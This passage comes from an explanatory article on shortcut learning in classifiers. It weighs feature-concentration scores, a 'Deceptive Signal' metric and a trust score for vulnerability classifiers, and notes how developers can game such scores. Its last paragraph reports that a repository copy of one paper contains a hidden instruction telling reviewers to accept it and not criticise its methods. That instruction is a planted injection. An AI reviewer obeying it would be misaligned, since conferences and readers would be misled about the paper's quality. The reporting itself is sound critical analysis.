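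Kheiri and colleagues combine the two changes into a Deceptive Signal, which is the change in the error rate for the missing cancer type minus the change for the included type. Here it is 0.58 − (−0.57) = 1.15, and it can range from −2 to 2. Averaged over five training runs, the signal was positive in all 30 combinations of network, test centre and missing cancer type. The averages ranged from 0.13 to 1.15, although the error rates listed with the highest one imply only 0.37.

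The signal probably overstates the shortcut. Half of the 1.15 comes from fewer errors on squamous cell images, which would also happen if the network had learned more about that cancer. The extra errors on adenocarcinoma are stronger evidence, but adding images of only one cancer type also made that type more common in training, which could have increased those errors on images from any centre.

### Finding a bad reason and correcting it

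When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the networks learned the complex ones, which offers some support for the premise that developers can correct a bad reason once they find it. A real dataset may contain several shortcuts, though, and a network that loses one can switch to another.

Removing a shortcut can also be technically difficult. Bender and colleagues repaired the effects of broken sensors, reduced noise and aligned the images, but a network could still identify the device perfectly. They got a classifier to treat the devices similarly by balancing the training data so that healthy people and patients were equally common on each device, but this meant leaving out some of the data.

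A suspicious feature may also contain useful information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that the hospital or scanner can correlate with disease severity or how doctors refer patients, so making a model ignore it can remove a shortcut, a legitimate signal or both. The review also distinguishes between encoding a cue and relying on it. Even if someone can work out the hospital from a network's internal signals, the network's diagnosis may not depend on it.

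Developers may also have little incentive to correct the model. Replacing the hospital model with the symptom model would lower accuracy on the original data from 90% to 85%, and the benefit would appear only at another hospital. A developer whose performance targets use only the original data might keep the shortcut.

### Decisions that need many features

Sometimes a decision should rest on many features because each provides only weak evidence. For example, a classifier might follow the majority of many features that each point to the right answer 60% of the time, independently of the others.

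| Features, equally weighted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

The effective number of features equals the number in the first column, so a concentration score would rank the classifiers in exactly the wrong order. Real features overlap in what they measure, so adding more would help less than in the table. A decision can reasonably depend on one feature, such as the result of a reliable laboratory test, if that feature is nearly conclusive.

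*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that, in tasks that depend on texture, networks learned from a few low-frequency components (gradual changes across an image) even though many high-frequency components (fine detail) predicted the label better. A concentration score over these components would be higher for the networks that used the weaker evidence.

Using many features can also make a classifier harder to fool. Shah and colleagues describe a classifier that averages the evidence from all d features in one of their artificial datasets. An attacker would have to change a number of features proportional to d to reverse its decision, whereas a small change to the simplest feature was enough to fool the networks they trained. In such tasks, a fall in concentration can be a sign of improvement, as it was when dropout reduced a classifier's over-reliance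 on one concept.

### Choosing models by their score

The risk increases when developers use the score to choose between models. Suppose a developer trains 100 models with similar accuracy, 20 of which rely on a shortcut, and keeps only those above a certain concentration score. If 16 of the 20 shortcut models pass but only 20 of the 80 sound ones do, the proportion that rely on a shortcut rises from 20% to 44% (16 of 36). If shortcut models were no more concentrated than the others, the proportion would stay at 20%.

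A developer under pressure to reach a target can also raise a score such as the Gini index without changing what the classifier relies on, for example by adding unused features or lowering LIME's word limit.

*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) proposes choosing medical models by a total score. It scores each model on qualities such as privacy, fairness and interpretability, multiplies each score by a weight the user chooses, and recommends the model with the highest total. One of the qualities is whether the model's most important features match what clinicians expect, such as haemoglobin and ferritin (an iron-storing protein) for iron deficiency. This is a better target than concentration because it concerns which features the model relies on rather than how few.

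Lotfian Delouee and colleagues derive the scores in their case studies from each model's documented design instead of measuring them. A model can therefore score well because its design makes important features easy to identify, even if it would rely on a shortcut in a particular hospital. They don't report any developers gaming the scores. It is safer to first require good results at a hospital that contributed no training data, then use concentration to choose between the models that pass.

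### A trust score for software vulnerabilities

Another approach is to compare a classifier's important features with an official standard. *Automated Trust-Aware Software Vulnerability Scoring via Explainable Feature Alignment* (Mirtaheri, Majd and colleagues, 2025) does this for classifiers that read descriptions of software vulnerabilities and predict the eight parts of a standard severity rating, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network.

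The method uses Integrated Gradients to find the most influential words and compares each with the official definitions. A language model turns the words and definitions into lists of numbers, and their cosine similarity measures how close they are in meaning, with 1 as the highest value. The method then selects the similarities above a threshold, which works out as the upper quartile plus one standard deviation. The trust score is

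trust = α × Sₜ + β × Sₐ × (1 − δₜ/δₐ).

Sₜ and δₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the selected similarities, and Sₐ and δₐ are those of all the similarities. The weights add up to 1, with α = δₐSₜ/(δₜSₐ + δₐSₜ).

The last part of the formula, which Mirtaheri and colleagues call a dispersion penalty, depends on how much the similarities vary, not on how many words the decision is spread over. Suppose Sₐ is 0.5 and δₐ is 0.2. If ten equally influential words each have a similarity of 0.8, there is no penalty and the trust score is 0.80. If only two words pass the threshold, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, the score is 0.67. The decision based on fewer words gets the lower score, so the trust score doesn't measure concentration.

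The researchers compared classifiers trained on full descriptions with classifiers trained on descriptions with the most important keywords removed. The table shows three of the rating's eight parts. The trust scores have a maximum of 100 and apply to one possible answer for each part.

| Part of the rating | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, keywords removed | Trust, full text | Trust, keywords removed |
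|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (network) | 90% | 89% | 70 | 25 |
| Scope (changed) | 96% | 96% | 85 | 38 |
| Confidentiality (high) | 84% | 83% | 90 | 14 |

Averaged over all 22 answers, the trust score was 68 with the full text and 30 without the keywords. Mirtaheri and colleagues conclude that the classifiers without the keywords relied on superficial patterns that couldn't be seen from accuracy. The experiment does show that classifiers can use other words when the most important ones are removed, so deleting features may not correct a model.

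This result is weaker evidence that the score measures trustworthiness. Removing the keywords also removed many of the words most likely to match the definitions, so a large drop was almost guaranteed. The remaining words could still be good evidence in less official language. The study didn't test whether low scores predict mistakes on new data, or whether security experts agree with the scores. The copy in the University of Palermo's repository also contains an instruction for reviewers to accept the paper and not to criticize its methods, so the paper's acceptance by a conference is less reassuring than usual.
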